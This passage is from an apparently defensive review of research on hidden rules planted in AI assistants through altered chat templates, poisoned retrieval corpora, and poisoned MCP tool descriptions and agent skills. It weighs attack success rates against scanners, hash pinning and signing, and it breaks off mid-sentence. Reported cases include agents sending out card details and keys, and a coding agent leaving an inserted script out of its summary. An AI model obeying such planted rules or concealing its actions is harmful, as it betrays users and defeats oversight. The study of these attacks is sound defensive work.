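Across 18 models, average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when the altered template and the trigger were both present. In the other two conditions, accuracy differed from the baseline by an average of 1.7 percentage points and at most 6.

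Without the trigger, the original and altered templates gave the model identical text, so the template can't have caused the small differences in results. These differences, such as one question in 500 for Llama, presumably come from slight numerical differences between runs.

Larger models tended to follow the hidden instruction more reliably. Among the Llama models, accuracy under attack was 19.2% at 1 billion parameters, 7.2% at 8 billion and 0.2% at 70 billion, which is one correct answer out of 500. Qwen3-4B was the main exception to the overall pattern, still answering 67.6% of questions correctly. Fogel and colleagues link the attack's success to how well a model follows instructions, but note that they haven't shown a causal relationship.

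In a second experiment, the hidden instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The models never did so if either the altered template or the trigger was missing. With both present, they included the address in an average of 90% of answers when it had to be in plain view, 81% when it had to be in an invisible part of the text, and 67% when it had to be encoded. The results also held in four programs for running models, because each runs the template before the model computes anything.

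### Weaker results with agents

The researchers then gave altered templates to agents that use tools. In one demonstration, a web-browsing agent bought goods from a mock shop. The trigger was text on the checkout page, not anything the user had typed. In all four triggered runs, the agent sent the fake card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as normal. It sent nothing in three runs without the trigger, but those runs used a different task that never reached the checkout.

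In another demonstration, a coding agent added a hostile script to a web application in all five triggered runs. Its summary for the developer described the legitimate changes but not the script.

These demonstrations are small, and the researchers set them up to show what is possible. Two standard agent benchmarks give a more mixed picture. In AgentDojo, the attacker wants the agent to carry out an extra task, such as a payment. In Agent Security Bench, the attacker wants it to use a particular tool:

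| Model | AgentDojo, altered template and trigger | Agent Security Bench, original template, no trigger | Agent Security Bench, altered template, no trigger | Agent Security Bench, altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 1.7% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 17.2% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

In AgentDojo, the rate without the trigger never exceeded 0.8%. In Agent Security Bench, GPT-OSS-20B chose the attacker's tool in 17.2% of cases with no attack, probably because the tool's description sounded useful. The altered template therefore raised the rate by only about 16 percentage points for that model, and about 10 for Qwen3-8B.

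Fogel and colleagues argue that Qwen3-8B's low score in AgentDojo isn't a safety property. The model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and in about 46% of its failed runs that reasoning dealt only with the user's task and overlooked the hidden instruction. In another 28%, the model ran out of space before it finished reasoning, and in 15% it got the target account number wrong. If all the runs in the last two groups had succeeded, the attack's success rate would have been about 54%, not far below the rate for the other two models. The comparison also isn't entirely fair, because only the other two models' instructions included ready-made details for the tool call. Still, overlooking the instruction in nearly half the failures does limit the attack, even if the model didn't do it on purpose.

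The same reasoning could help auditors find the hidden instruction. In every AgentDojo run where the attack succeeded, Qwen3-8B's reasoning explicitly referred to the instruction before the model acted on it. An operator who logs the reasoning would have a record of the rule, but only after the trigger had arrived. Users might also notice a problem, because the agents completed fewer of their tasks. Mistral-8B's success rate on users' tasks in AgentDojo fell from 35% to 16% under attack.

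Defences against prompt injection made little difference. Most mark or filter text that arrives from documents and tools, but the template inserts its instruction into the system part of the context. One defence cut the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

### The upload test

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, the largest public hub for open models, and later removed them. The hub's automated scans flagged none of them, though the published evidence is a screenshot for one file, an altered copy of Phi-4. Wang and colleagues report that the hub's scans also missed their altered templates.

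The scans on Hugging Face's hub look for malicious code rather than hidden triggers. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub runs every file through the antivirus program ClamAV, which recognises known malware. Another scan looks for unsafe Pickle files. Two outside companies, Protect AI and JFrog, supply scanners that examine chat templates, but for code that could take over the computer. JFrog's *GGUF-SSTI* recommends searching the template for strings associated with running system commands. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101*, which covers Protect AI's check, suggests running the template in a sandbox and watching for a security error.

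A template that only adds a sentence to the context causes no such error. The sample code in *PAIT GGUF 101* also runs the template without a conversation, so a branch triggered by a phrase in the user's message would never run. These scanners work as designed, but a clean result means only that they found no malicious code.

The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face in June 2025. A week later, the company decided the problem wasn't a vulnerability in its system but said it would consider the issue in future versions. LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

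There is no public sign that the hub has changed its practice since then. In July 2026 the menu of Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* listed scans for malware, Pickle files and leaked passwords, along with the two outside scanners, but nothing for hidden instructions in templates. In the abstract of a November talk, published by the software-security organisation OWASP (2026), Fogel and Hofman say that none of the hub's scanners checks the template, which is slightly overstated because two of them look there for code. Hugging Face does act on reports, though removing known files doesn't require a new scan. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, identified five malicious models, some with altered templates. Two days later the hub had disabled all five, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026).

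### Reading and comparing templates

The chat template is probably the easiest place outside the weights to inspect for a hidden rule, since whoever has the model usually has the template too. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) describes the obstacle to inspecting it as practical, because people don't yet treat templates as code that affects security.

Reading chat templates by hand is manageable, since an operator usually has only one to read. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files, but Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among them. At ten minutes each, one person could read all of those templates in about 520 hours.

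The operator also has to be sure of reading the right template. Fogel (2025), in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, warned that the template on a model's web page can differ from the one in the downloaded file. A repository often contains many GGUF files, and according to the notes to *Chat Template Editor*, an online tool, Hugging Face's interface returns the template from an arbitrary one. An attacker could therefore leave a clean template in the file whose template is displayed and alter the template in another. Mismatches also occur without an attacker. In a forum post, *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user found that the hub displayed a long template but sent a much simpler one to Ollama, a popular program for running models. The safe procedure is to extract the template from the file that will run and check that the program uses it.

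Comparing a template with the publisher's copy requires less judgement. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the templates from two files, compares their checksums and, if they differ, shows every added or removed line. An operator can run it automatically before each deployment. The added lines show up even if the attacker has disguised the rule. But the operator needs a trustworthy original, because the copies will match if the publisher planted the rule.

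### False alarms from customised templates

Many differences from the publisher's copy are harmless. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* is a user-written replacement for official templates that caused errors and stalled agents. An operator who installs it will see many changes, all intentional. Companies also add their own standing instructions or adapt templates to different software. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson examined about 156,000 GGUF models in January 2026 and compared the displayed templates with those inside the files. The mismatches generally had innocent explanations, such as a different target program.

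Fogel and colleagues conclude that comparing templates produces too many false alarms to be practical at scale. This seems right for a hub that receives uploads from thousands of people. But a single operator can read the differences once, approve them and record the template's checksum. A later mismatch then means that the template has changed. An operator who doesn't need the changes can skip this review by using the publisher's template instead of the bundled one.

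A hub could instead look for suspicious structure. Fogel and colleagues propose flagging templates that loop through the conversation, check the user's message for a specific string and add text to the system part of the context. Legitimate templates do each of these separately, but they rarely combine all three with commands to the model. The researchers say this kind of scanner would have caught their own files, but that is weak evidence because they knew what the files contained. According to OWASP, they have since released a scanner that combines similar rules with a classifier trained on a large collection of templates.

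This kind of scan needs no original for comparison, but it also raises false alarms. *GPT-OSS Improved Chat Template*, for example, is a hardened template that has to examine what users write because it checks messages for prompt injection. Fogel and colleagues also built protective templates, which mark the user's text as untrusted. Combined with a cautious system prompt, these templates raised seven models' refusal rate for malicious requests by about 12 percentage points on average. A scanner that rejected every template with unusual conditions would discourage people from using such protections. *Canary* therefore presents its findings for human review, not as verdicts. The scan can also miss rules, because an attacker who knows which patterns it looks for can disguise a condition to avoid matching them.

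### Signing

A digital signature would let a customised template pass without a line-by-line comparison. The publisher signs the template, and the operator's software checks the signature before loading the template. The check fails if even one character has changed since signing. A company that modifies a template can sign its own version, and the operator then decides whether to trust that company.

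GGUF files currently circulate without signatures. Fogel and Hofman have proposed that CycloneDX, a standard format for listing software components, should treat the chat template as a separate component with its own hash and signature. At present, an operator could list a model as a single item without recording which template came with it.

A signature identifies who approved a template and proves that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't prove that the template is harmless. If a reseller of vendor X had published the purchasing assistant's model and signed the template with the rule already in it, the signature would be valid, and someone would still have to read the template to find the rule.

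## Experiments with poisoned retrieval corpora

An assistant's retrieval corpus may contain millions of passages, many written by strangers, so it is harder for an operator to review than a single chat template. An attacker can store a rule there just by getting a document into the collection.

### How a search picks passages

Engineers call the practice of adding search results to the context retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A small neural network, the retriever, turns every passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, and gives texts on similar subjects similar vectors. When a user asks a question, the retriever turns that into a vector too, and the software computes a similarity score for each passage. One common score is

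```
S(q, p) = ⟨f(q), f(p)⟩ / ( ‖f(q)‖ · ‖f(p)‖ )
```

Here q is the question, p is a passage, and f(q) and f(p) are their vectors. The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. After dividing by the vectors' lengths, the score depends only on their directions, so two vectors that point the same way score 1. The k passages with the highest scores enter the context, and in many experiments k is five.

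Suppose the purchasing assistant has only three passages and adds the best two to the context. These scores are invented:

| Passage | "Which accounting software suits a firm of twelve?" | "Which printer suits an office of twelve?" |
|---|---|---|
| Independent guide to accounting software | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Independent guide to office printers | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Planted comparison that praises vendor X | 0.86 | 0.29 |

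For the first question, the search returns the planted comparison and the software guide. For the second, it returns the two independent guides, so the model never receives the planted text. The search itself acts as the trigger, so an auditor who asked only about printers would get the same answers as from a clean system.

Retrieval depends on how a document's score ranks against the others. If the corpus also held two accounting guides that scored 0.90 and 0.88, the planted comparison would not be retrieved for the first question either. The rule would then stay inactive until someone deleted one of those guides.

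### Getting retrieved and changing the answer

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions for a planted passage. The search has to return it for the target question, and the model then has to give the attacker's answer. For a single passage, the chance of success is

```
P(success) = P(search returns it) × P(attacker's answer | search returns it)
```

They took 100 factual questions from each of three public collections, chose a wrong answer to each, and added five planted texts per question. The attacker couldn't read the corpus or send queries to the retriever or the language model. These are the results with Google's PaLM 2, a leading model of the time:

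| Question collection | Passages in the corpus | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% |

Cruder attacks on Natural Questions show that both conditions matter. Planted texts that only repeated the question filled all five places in the context but produced the attacker's answer 3% of the time. Texts that contained only the false claim filled 48% of the places and succeeded 69% of the time.

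The set-up favours the attacker. With five planted texts and five places in the search results, the model usually saw no honest passage. The attacker also knew the exact question, and *POISONCRAFT* (2025) criticises earlier attacks for assuming too much knowledge of what users will ask. But the exact wording mattered little. When another model reworded the questions before the search, the attack still succeeded in 87%, 93% and 79% of cases. Against an agent that ran its own series of searches, the rates fell to 72%, 58% and 52%.

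Zou and colleagues mention biased product recommendations as a possible aim, but all their test questions had a single factual answer. The rates therefore don't directly apply to the vendor X rule.

### Trigger phrases that steer the search

An attacker may want planted entries that ordinary questions don't retrieve. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) searched for phrases that move any request containing them into an otherwise empty region of the vector space. The planted entries lie in the same region, so the system retrieves them as the nearest neighbours. Requests without the phrase stay among the legitimate entries, and the agents' accuracy on them fell by an average of 0.74 percentage points.

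AgentPoison planted 20 entries among 23,000 for a driving agent, 4 among 10,000 for a question-answering agent, and 2 among about 700 for an agent that handles health records. Some of these entries were records of an agent's past work, which makes them a form of agent memory. Across 12 combinations of agent, model and retriever, the search returned only planted entries in 81% of trials with the trigger. In those trials, the agent chose the target action 59% of the time. The paper's abstract gives an attack success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval rate but not the rate at which agents chose the target action.

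The paper also reports an end-to-end success rate of 63%, which is hard to reconcile with the other two figures, since multiplying them for each combination gives an average of about 49%. Part of the gap may come from trials in which only some of the returned entries were planted, but the end-to-end measure also seems to count failures that would have happened without the attack. In one question-answering set-up, a rival attack scored 45% end to end, even though the search returned its entries in only 1.2% of trials and the agent never chose the target action. That agent answered only 51% of questions correctly when there was no attack.

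### Tampering with the retriever

PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison leave the retriever unchanged. *TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) plants texts in the corpus and also trains the retriever to return them when a question contains a trigger. An attacker could publish the altered retriever and the corpus together as a ready-made knowledge package. Some of the triggers were common ways of phrasing a question, which users might type by chance.

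With triggers that only the attacker would use, four models of about 7 billion parameters gave exactly the attacker's answer on 76.5% to 90% of test items from Natural Questions. On ordinary questions, the exact-match accuracy of one of these models, Vicuna, fell from 42.0% to 39.3%.

The altered retriever stores part of the trigger rule in its own weights, so a scan of the language model would miss it. Reading the corpus could reveal the planted texts, but not which questions retrieve them. If the publisher offers a trustworthy original, comparing checksums would expose the altered retriever, and reinstalling the original would break the link between the trigger and the planted texts. Those texts would still be in the corpus, however, and might match some questions anyway. In a PoisonedRAG attack, the checksums would match because the attack leaves the retriever unchanged.

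### Longer pipelines and newer models

Most real systems cut long documents into chunks before the search, and afterwards a second model, called a reranker, often reorders the results by reading each one together with the question. *Confundo* (2026) argues that earlier attacks work only when little of this processing is needed, for example when the documents are very short.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested this by running three published attacks, and one of their own, in a simple pipeline and a fuller one. These are the success rates with GPT-4o on Natural Questions:

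| Attack | Search only | Chunking, search and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88% | 13% |
| RAG Paradox | 90% | 15% |
| Joint-GCG | 94% | 32% |
| Attack adapted to the fuller pipeline | 93% | 92% |

The fall from 88% to 13% is surprisingly large. The chunks were 128 to 512 characters long, and the misleading part of a PoisonedRAG text is only about 30 words, so the whole text should fit into the largest chunks. Reranking probably accounts for much of the drop. When Nie and colleagues optimised their own attack only for the search step, it succeeded just 14% of the time. But an operator can't rely on this protection, because it disappeared once the attacker took the pipeline into account.

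In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) used newer models and 67,941 documents from a question-and-answer site about computer security. His attack works only if two planted documents reach the model's context together. Plain vector search returned both among the top five results in 19 of 50 attempts (38%). In only 3 of the 50 attempts (6%) did the documents also meet his test for staying dormant, which was to appear in fewer than 30% of ordinary searches.

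Thornton then combined the vector search with a keyword search:

```
score = α · v + (1 − α) · b
```

Here v is the vector similarity and b is the keyword match, both rescaled from 0 to 1. With α at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, none of the 50 attempts got both documents into the results. When the attacker optimised for both kinds of search, all 25 new attempts did, and 20% to 44% also stayed dormant.

Thornton compares these last figures with the original 38%, which doesn't account for dormancy. On the stricter measure, which does, success rose from 6% to between 20% and 44%, although the second test used a sample of only 2,000 documents, which makes retrieval easier. He recommends setting α to 0.5 or lower, but his own results support 0.7, where the original attack failed completely and the adapted one had its lowest success rate.

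In a corpus of Wikipedia articles, the planted documents appeared in more than 90% of ordinary test searches, so even a brief audit would probably have found them. Such documents are harder to find in a corpus that already contains material about security.

Once both documents were in the context, the attack succeeded in 7 of 15 scenarios with GPT-5.3, 8 with the much older GPT-4o, 9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 with Llama 4. These counts come largely from matching text and may overstate the harm. An AI judge found a safety violation in only one of Claude's 15 answers. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) found in a different test that a planted document could get 15 of 18 models with command-line access to run hostile software.

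### Filtering passages and checking agreement

One simple filter uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text and is high for gibberish. Zou and colleagues found that their planted texts had about the same perplexity as clean ones, so a threshold that caught most of them would also reject a large share of clean passages. *SilentRetrieval* (2026), however, describes PoisonedRAG's texts as very easy for such filters to catch. The two papers may cover different versions of the attack, one of which alters words to suit a known retriever. Removing exact duplicates didn't reduce the success rate, because each planted text was worded differently.

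Other defences look for agreement among sources. The easiest is to retrieve more passages, so that genuine ones outnumber planted ones. With 50 passages in the context, at most five planted, PoisonedRAG still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. A vote among the retrieved passages doesn't help if all of them are planted, which AgentPoison is designed to achieve. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that an attack limited to one text per question outperformed earlier attacks, even though a single planted text should lose such a vote.

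Nie and colleagues tested four more elaborate defences against their adapted attack. TrustRAG, which groups passages by their vectors and resolves conflicts by checking which claims are consistent, reduced the attack's success rate from 89–96% to 68–79%. AstuteRAG, which weighs the passages against information the model learned in training, left the rate at 70–78%. The lowest success rate under any defence was 65%. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which covers 13 attacks, similarly found that defences built into the retrieval and answering process gave limited protection against attacks that make the system give an answer the attacker chose, but worked better against attacks that only stop it from answering.

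An operator with white-box access can also monitor the model's activations while it answers, as *RevPRAG* (2024) does. This can detect poisoning only after the search has returned a planted passage.

### Tracing answers and restricting who can add documents

Tracing starts from a suspicious answer and works back to the passages that caused it. The simplest method is to remove one passage at a time and rerun the assistant, which takes five extra runs for five passages. If removing the planted comparison also removes vendor X from the answer, the operator knows which document to delete and can look up where it came from. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) cites ContextCite, a tool that attributes a model's output to parts of its context.

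Removing passages one at a time can fail to show which ones caused an answer when several say the same thing. If PoisonedRAG has filled all five places, removing any one passage leaves four planted texts, and the answer may not change. Testing every combination of five passages takes 32 runs, which is practical for a single complaint. It is harder to know which answers to trace. Zou and colleagues considered it slow and not very practical to check the retrieved texts by hand after every error, because errors can have many other causes. They didn't measure how well tracing would work.

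All these attacks require someone to add or change documents, so restricting who can do that should block them. None of the experiments varied this restriction, so they don't show how well it works. Thornton assumes that the defender can't prevent the planting. How much a restriction would help depends on where the documents come from. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, and also mention fake news, malicious websites and company insiders. If the purchasing assistant searched only documents that an employee had approved, strangers couldn't plant anything directly. But the employee might approve the comparison that praises vendor X, and the assistant would have fewer recent product reviews to draw on.

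### Auditing a large, changing corpus

An auditor with access to the corpus can read its passages, unlike the numbers in a weight file. But reading all 2.7 million passages in the Natural Questions corpus at ten seconds each would take about 7,400 hours. A random sample of 10,000 would have less than a 2% chance of including any of five planted passages. An AI reader could cover the whole corpus, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate passages, someone would have to sort through about 27,000 false alarms to find those five.

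The reader would also have to recognise a planted passage. The comparison that praises vendor X contains no instruction and may contain no false statement. In Thornton's experiment, the first document of each pair on its own never led to malicious output in any of the five models, so an auditor who tested documents one at a time would have passed it.

Testing the assistant with ordinary questions may work no better. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that the attacker hadn't targeted. The search returned a planted text for three of them, and no answer changed. When the attacker had tuned the texts to the retriever, the search returned one for only nine questions, and four answers changed.

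Search logs offer another way in. Thornton's best detector compares how often the search returns a document for sensitive and for ordinary questions:

```
QPD(d) = sensitive(d) / ( sensitive(d) + ordinary(d) )
```

Here sensitive(d) and ordinary(d) are how frequently document d appears in each group of searches. A value near 1 is suspicious. On the security corpus, the detector found one in six planted documents at a setting that produced about seven alerts a day. On the Wikipedia corpus, it found two in three with about ten alerts a day. Cheng and colleagues suggest looking for unusual clusters of vectors before connecting a corpus to a model, but they didn't test this.

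For a rule like vendor X, starting from the topics on which somebody could profit from a biased answer would probably be more efficient. An auditor could list 200 product categories, run one typical question for each, and read the top five passages, checking who wrote each one and who benefits from it. The auditor would read at most 1,000 passages. This would miss an AgentPoison entry, because no typical question maps to its region of the vector space. The operator would also have to record who adds each document and repeat the searches after updates, since deleting a legitimate guide can bring an old planted passage into the top five.

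## Experiments with tool definitions and agent skills

Most harnesses put the definitions of all connected tools into the context with every request, so whoever writes a tool's description can influence the model before the user has asked anything. A planted document, by contrast, reaches the model only when a search returns it.

### How a description enters the context

Many assistants connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The harness loads the tool definitions from every connected MCP server into the context before the model can call any tool, so a description can affect the model even if the tool never runs. It can also affect how the model uses other tools. Suppose the purchasing assistant has a currency converter from one server and a software catalogue from another. If the converter's description contained the vendor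 X rule, the assistant might recommend vendor X whatever the catalogue returned. An auditor who tested only the catalogue would find nothing wrong with it.

For each tool, there are four things to check:

| Object | How it could favour vendor X | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Description, including the text for each parameter | A sentence tells the model to prefer vendor X | The full text that the model receives |
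| Code | The search function always puts vendor X first | The program that actually runs |
| Returned results | A catalogue entry contains an instruction to recommend vendor X | Logs of the tool's output |
| Later update | A new version changes any of the above | A record of the approved version |

### The first report and MCPTox

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) was the first public report of what the company named tool poisoning. The company connected the coding agent Cursor to a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Instructions in the tool's description led the agent to read the user's private login keys and send them to the tool as an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but even the expanded dialog didn't show the keys. In a second test, the adding tool's description led the agent to misuse an email tool from a different, trusted server, sending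 messages to the attacker instead of the recipient the user had named.

These were demonstrations on one product. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often such attacks work, using 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and 1,348 test cases. Each case paired a harmless request with one poisoned tool definition, placed among the server's legitimate ones. They counted an attack as successful only if the model tried to use a legitimate tool for the attacker's purpose. The poisoned tool never ran, so an audit of its code would not have revealed the attack, and a log of tool calls would have listed only legitimate tools.

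Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed one detail of a legitimate call, such as an email's recipient, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model, but still less than 3% of the time. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the instruction. In 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself, which an operator would be unlikely to consider safe.

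Wang and colleagues also copied commands from a benchmark of poisoned tool results into tool descriptions. The copied commands succeeded 0.1% of the time on a model where MCPTox's own cases succeeded 41.8% of the time. The researchers think the commands failed because they didn't specify when to act. If so, a reviewer should look for text that tells the model when to do something with another tool.

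Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their strongest evidence is that turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate at all four sizes of Qwen3 they tested, for example from 23.7% to 58.5% at 32 billion parameters. The effect of size is less clear. With reasoning on, the rate was 41.8% at 8 billion parameters, 27.1% at 14 billion, 58.5% at 32 billion and 50.6% at 235 billion.

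### Results with newer models

By 2026, some of the most capable models had become the hardest to fool. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 18 models on 45 attack scenarios. They ran each combination in 11 agent frameworks, which are software libraries for building a harness, and through one direct connection to the model. The agents could make real tool calls, and most of the attacks tried to steal a planted secret. The overall success rate was 22.9%, but it varied enormously between models:

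| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Newer Claude models resisted the attacks much better than older ones, while Mistral's newer model did worse than its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli suspect that each company's safety training matters more than a model's size or age. Refusals also became more common. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times in 530 trials, citing the poisoned description. But in 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection and carried it out anyway.

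The lowest rates may not hold for other attacks, because the scenarios use published techniques that the models may have seen in training. Following the vendor X rule is also less obviously harmful than sending out a password, so a model that refuses to steal a password may still give a biased recommendation.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which tested browser tools, found a similar split. Attacks that relied on the wording of a tool's description mostly became less effective against newer models, by up to 18 percentage points. Attacks that exploited how the protocol handles tools still succeeded in 94% to 100% of cases.

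Most of the frameworks made little difference. Nine of the 12 set-ups had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none checked the content of descriptions. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it rejects a tool whose name is already in use, which blocked 14 of the scenarios. The Model Context Protocol specification doesn't require this check. It only recommends that names be unique within one server and that clients have some way to tell duplicates apart.

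### Skills and rules files

A skill is a folder that contains instructions for an agent and can also contain scripts. The agent opens it when a task needs it. Until then, the agent's context holds only the skill's name, location and short description, so a log of unrelated work would not contain the instructions.

*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) added harmful instructions to 23 skills and combined them with ordinary tasks to make 202 test pairs. Agents carried out the plainly destructive instructions, such as deleting files, in 8.5% of runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.9% with Opus 4.5, 46.3% with Sonnet 4.5 and 68.3% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Haiku had the lowest rate despite being the smallest of the three Claude models, so capability again doesn't predict the result.

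Other instructions were harmful only in some companies. Uploading each document to a backup server, for example, may be company policy or theft. When the system prompt said that such an action broke the rules, three models still performed it in 26.1% of cases on average. If the attacker could also add a sentence to the skill's short description, the rate rose to 43.7%. Attacks in these context-dependent cases succeeded 71.8% of the time when the harmful part was hidden in a script and 53.8% when it was written in the instructions. Agents often ran the script without reading it, so an auditor has to open every file in the folder.

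Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, studied skills that give no harmful instruction at all. The harmful code is in the documentation's examples and templates, which an agent may copy and run while doing an ordinary task. The researchers wrote 81 such skills by hand and used an AI model to expand the collection to 1,070. They tested all of them with eight combinations of agent and model, including these six:

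| Agent and model | Wrote or ran the harmful code | Ran it | Run ended in an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 16.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| OpenHands, Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 33.5% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

By comparison, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code never obeyed when the skill contained an explicit harmful instruction instead.

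Attacks on Codex succeeded in about 30% of the runs that finished. Codex has the lowest rate in the first column only because the researchers counted errors as failed attacks.

OpenHands relies on the model's own caution, whereas Claude Code also reviews permissions. This extra layer seems to have mattered with Sonnet, since code ran for 25 skills in Claude Code and 115 in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues conclude that the layer hardly matters for a well-trained model, because only five skills that Sonnet refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands. But that count leaves out code that Sonnet had only written out in Claude Code, which OpenHands probably ran.

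Coding agents also load rules files and settings from the project they work on, so anyone who can add a file to the project may be able to instruct the agent. Qu and colleagues examined a few such cases. Gemini CLI automatically trusted the project folder when it ran inside an automated build system, so a settings file in the project could approve commands in advance. Google confirmed the vulnerability. In response to a separate report, the OpenHands developers added a warning to the system prompt that project content is untrusted. The agent then refused all three attacks that had previously worked, though three attacks is a very small test.

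### Human review and automated scanning

A person who reviews a tool has to read exactly what the model receives. Approval screens often show a shortened version, and *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes tool definitions that look different to the approver than to the model. The benchmarks don't measure how many poisoned definitions a careful human reader would catch.

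Automated scanners are easier to measure. Shaikh and Montaruli built one that looks for instruction-like wording, encoded text and unusual length. Qu and colleagues tried an existing scanner, SkillScan, on their poisoned skills, and Schmotz and colleagues asked AI models to judge whether skills were safe:

| Method | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern scanner for tool descriptions | 20 of 45 scenarios | 9 of 125 harmless descriptions |
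| SkillScan | 971 of 1,070 poisoned skills | No rate given |
| AI judges for skills | Most poisoned skills | 1% to 12% of clean skills, depending on the judge |

At a false-alarm rate of 7.2% per description, a clean server with 20 tools would have about a 78% chance of triggering at least one alarm if the errors were independent. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that legitimately mentioned another tool, the same feature that makes a poisoned description suspicious. In some of the scenarios that the scanner missed, the attack was outside the description, for example in a tool's results.

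SkillScan's high detection rate may not carry over to other attacks either. In *SkillJect* (2026), where the harmful operation was in a separate file, four other scanners had accuracies between 53.1% and 65.0%. Of the 99 skills that SkillScan missed, 27 also got past a model's own defences.

AI judges have a different weakness, as most of them rejected the action in a skill even when a company's policy authorised it. They might also reject a skill in which an honest reseller of vendor X recommends its own product.

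Shaikh and Montaruli also cite MindGuard, which uses white-box access to examine how strongly the model draws on each part of its context. Its reported precision is 94% to 99%. Like other monitors of this kind, it works only while the poisoned definition is in the context.

### Fixing a version by its hash

A review covers only the version reviewed, and a server's owner can change a tool's description after the user has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. To catch this, a client can store a hash of the approved definition and compare it with the hash of the definition it receives each time the server sends its tool list. If the two differ, the client suspends the tool until the user approves the change. This check would detect an added sentence about vendor X as reliably as an added instruction to steal passwords, but it would miss a sentence that was already there at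 the first approval.

Invariant Labs recommended pinning versions in its first report. Ten days later it launched a scanner that looks for both poisoned descriptions and later changes (*Introducing MCP-Scan*, 2025). But checking for changes has not become standard. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined compares a tool's description with the previous one. In *SchemaCaps* (2026), Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee surveyed eight clients and scanners and found none that asks for approval again when a tool starts accepting a wider range of inputs, though they couldn't determine this for two of them.

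One reason may be that users would be interrupted too often. Ameur and colleagues examined 565 updates across 604 releases of 39 MCP servers. Asking users to re-approve a tool after every change to its description or inputs would have meant 2,004 approvals, or about three and a half per update. People who see that many requests may stop reading them.

One update to the tool Desktop Commander let the agent choose which command interpreter to use. Every old request still worked, but a safety rule written for one interpreter no longer covered everything the tool could run. At least 76 of the 580 backward-compatible changes to tools' inputs added or widened an input that affects what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the tool runs.

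Ameur and colleagues propose requiring approval only when a tool gains new freedom through its inputs, which would have meant 645 approvals. Their rule doesn't cover changes to the tool's description, so someone could add the vendor X sentence without needing approval. To catch tool poisoning, the operator still needs the more demanding check.

It is also unclear who should provide these checks. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected them all. The maintainers of MCP's software kit said the application should review tool calls. LangChain, which makes one of the frameworks, replied that its library is supposed to pass information unchanged, and Microsoft said its documentation treats MCP servers as trusted.

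### Clean descriptions and unseen code

A description can stay the same while the code behind it changes, and it may never have matched the code in the first place. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, define a mismatch as

```
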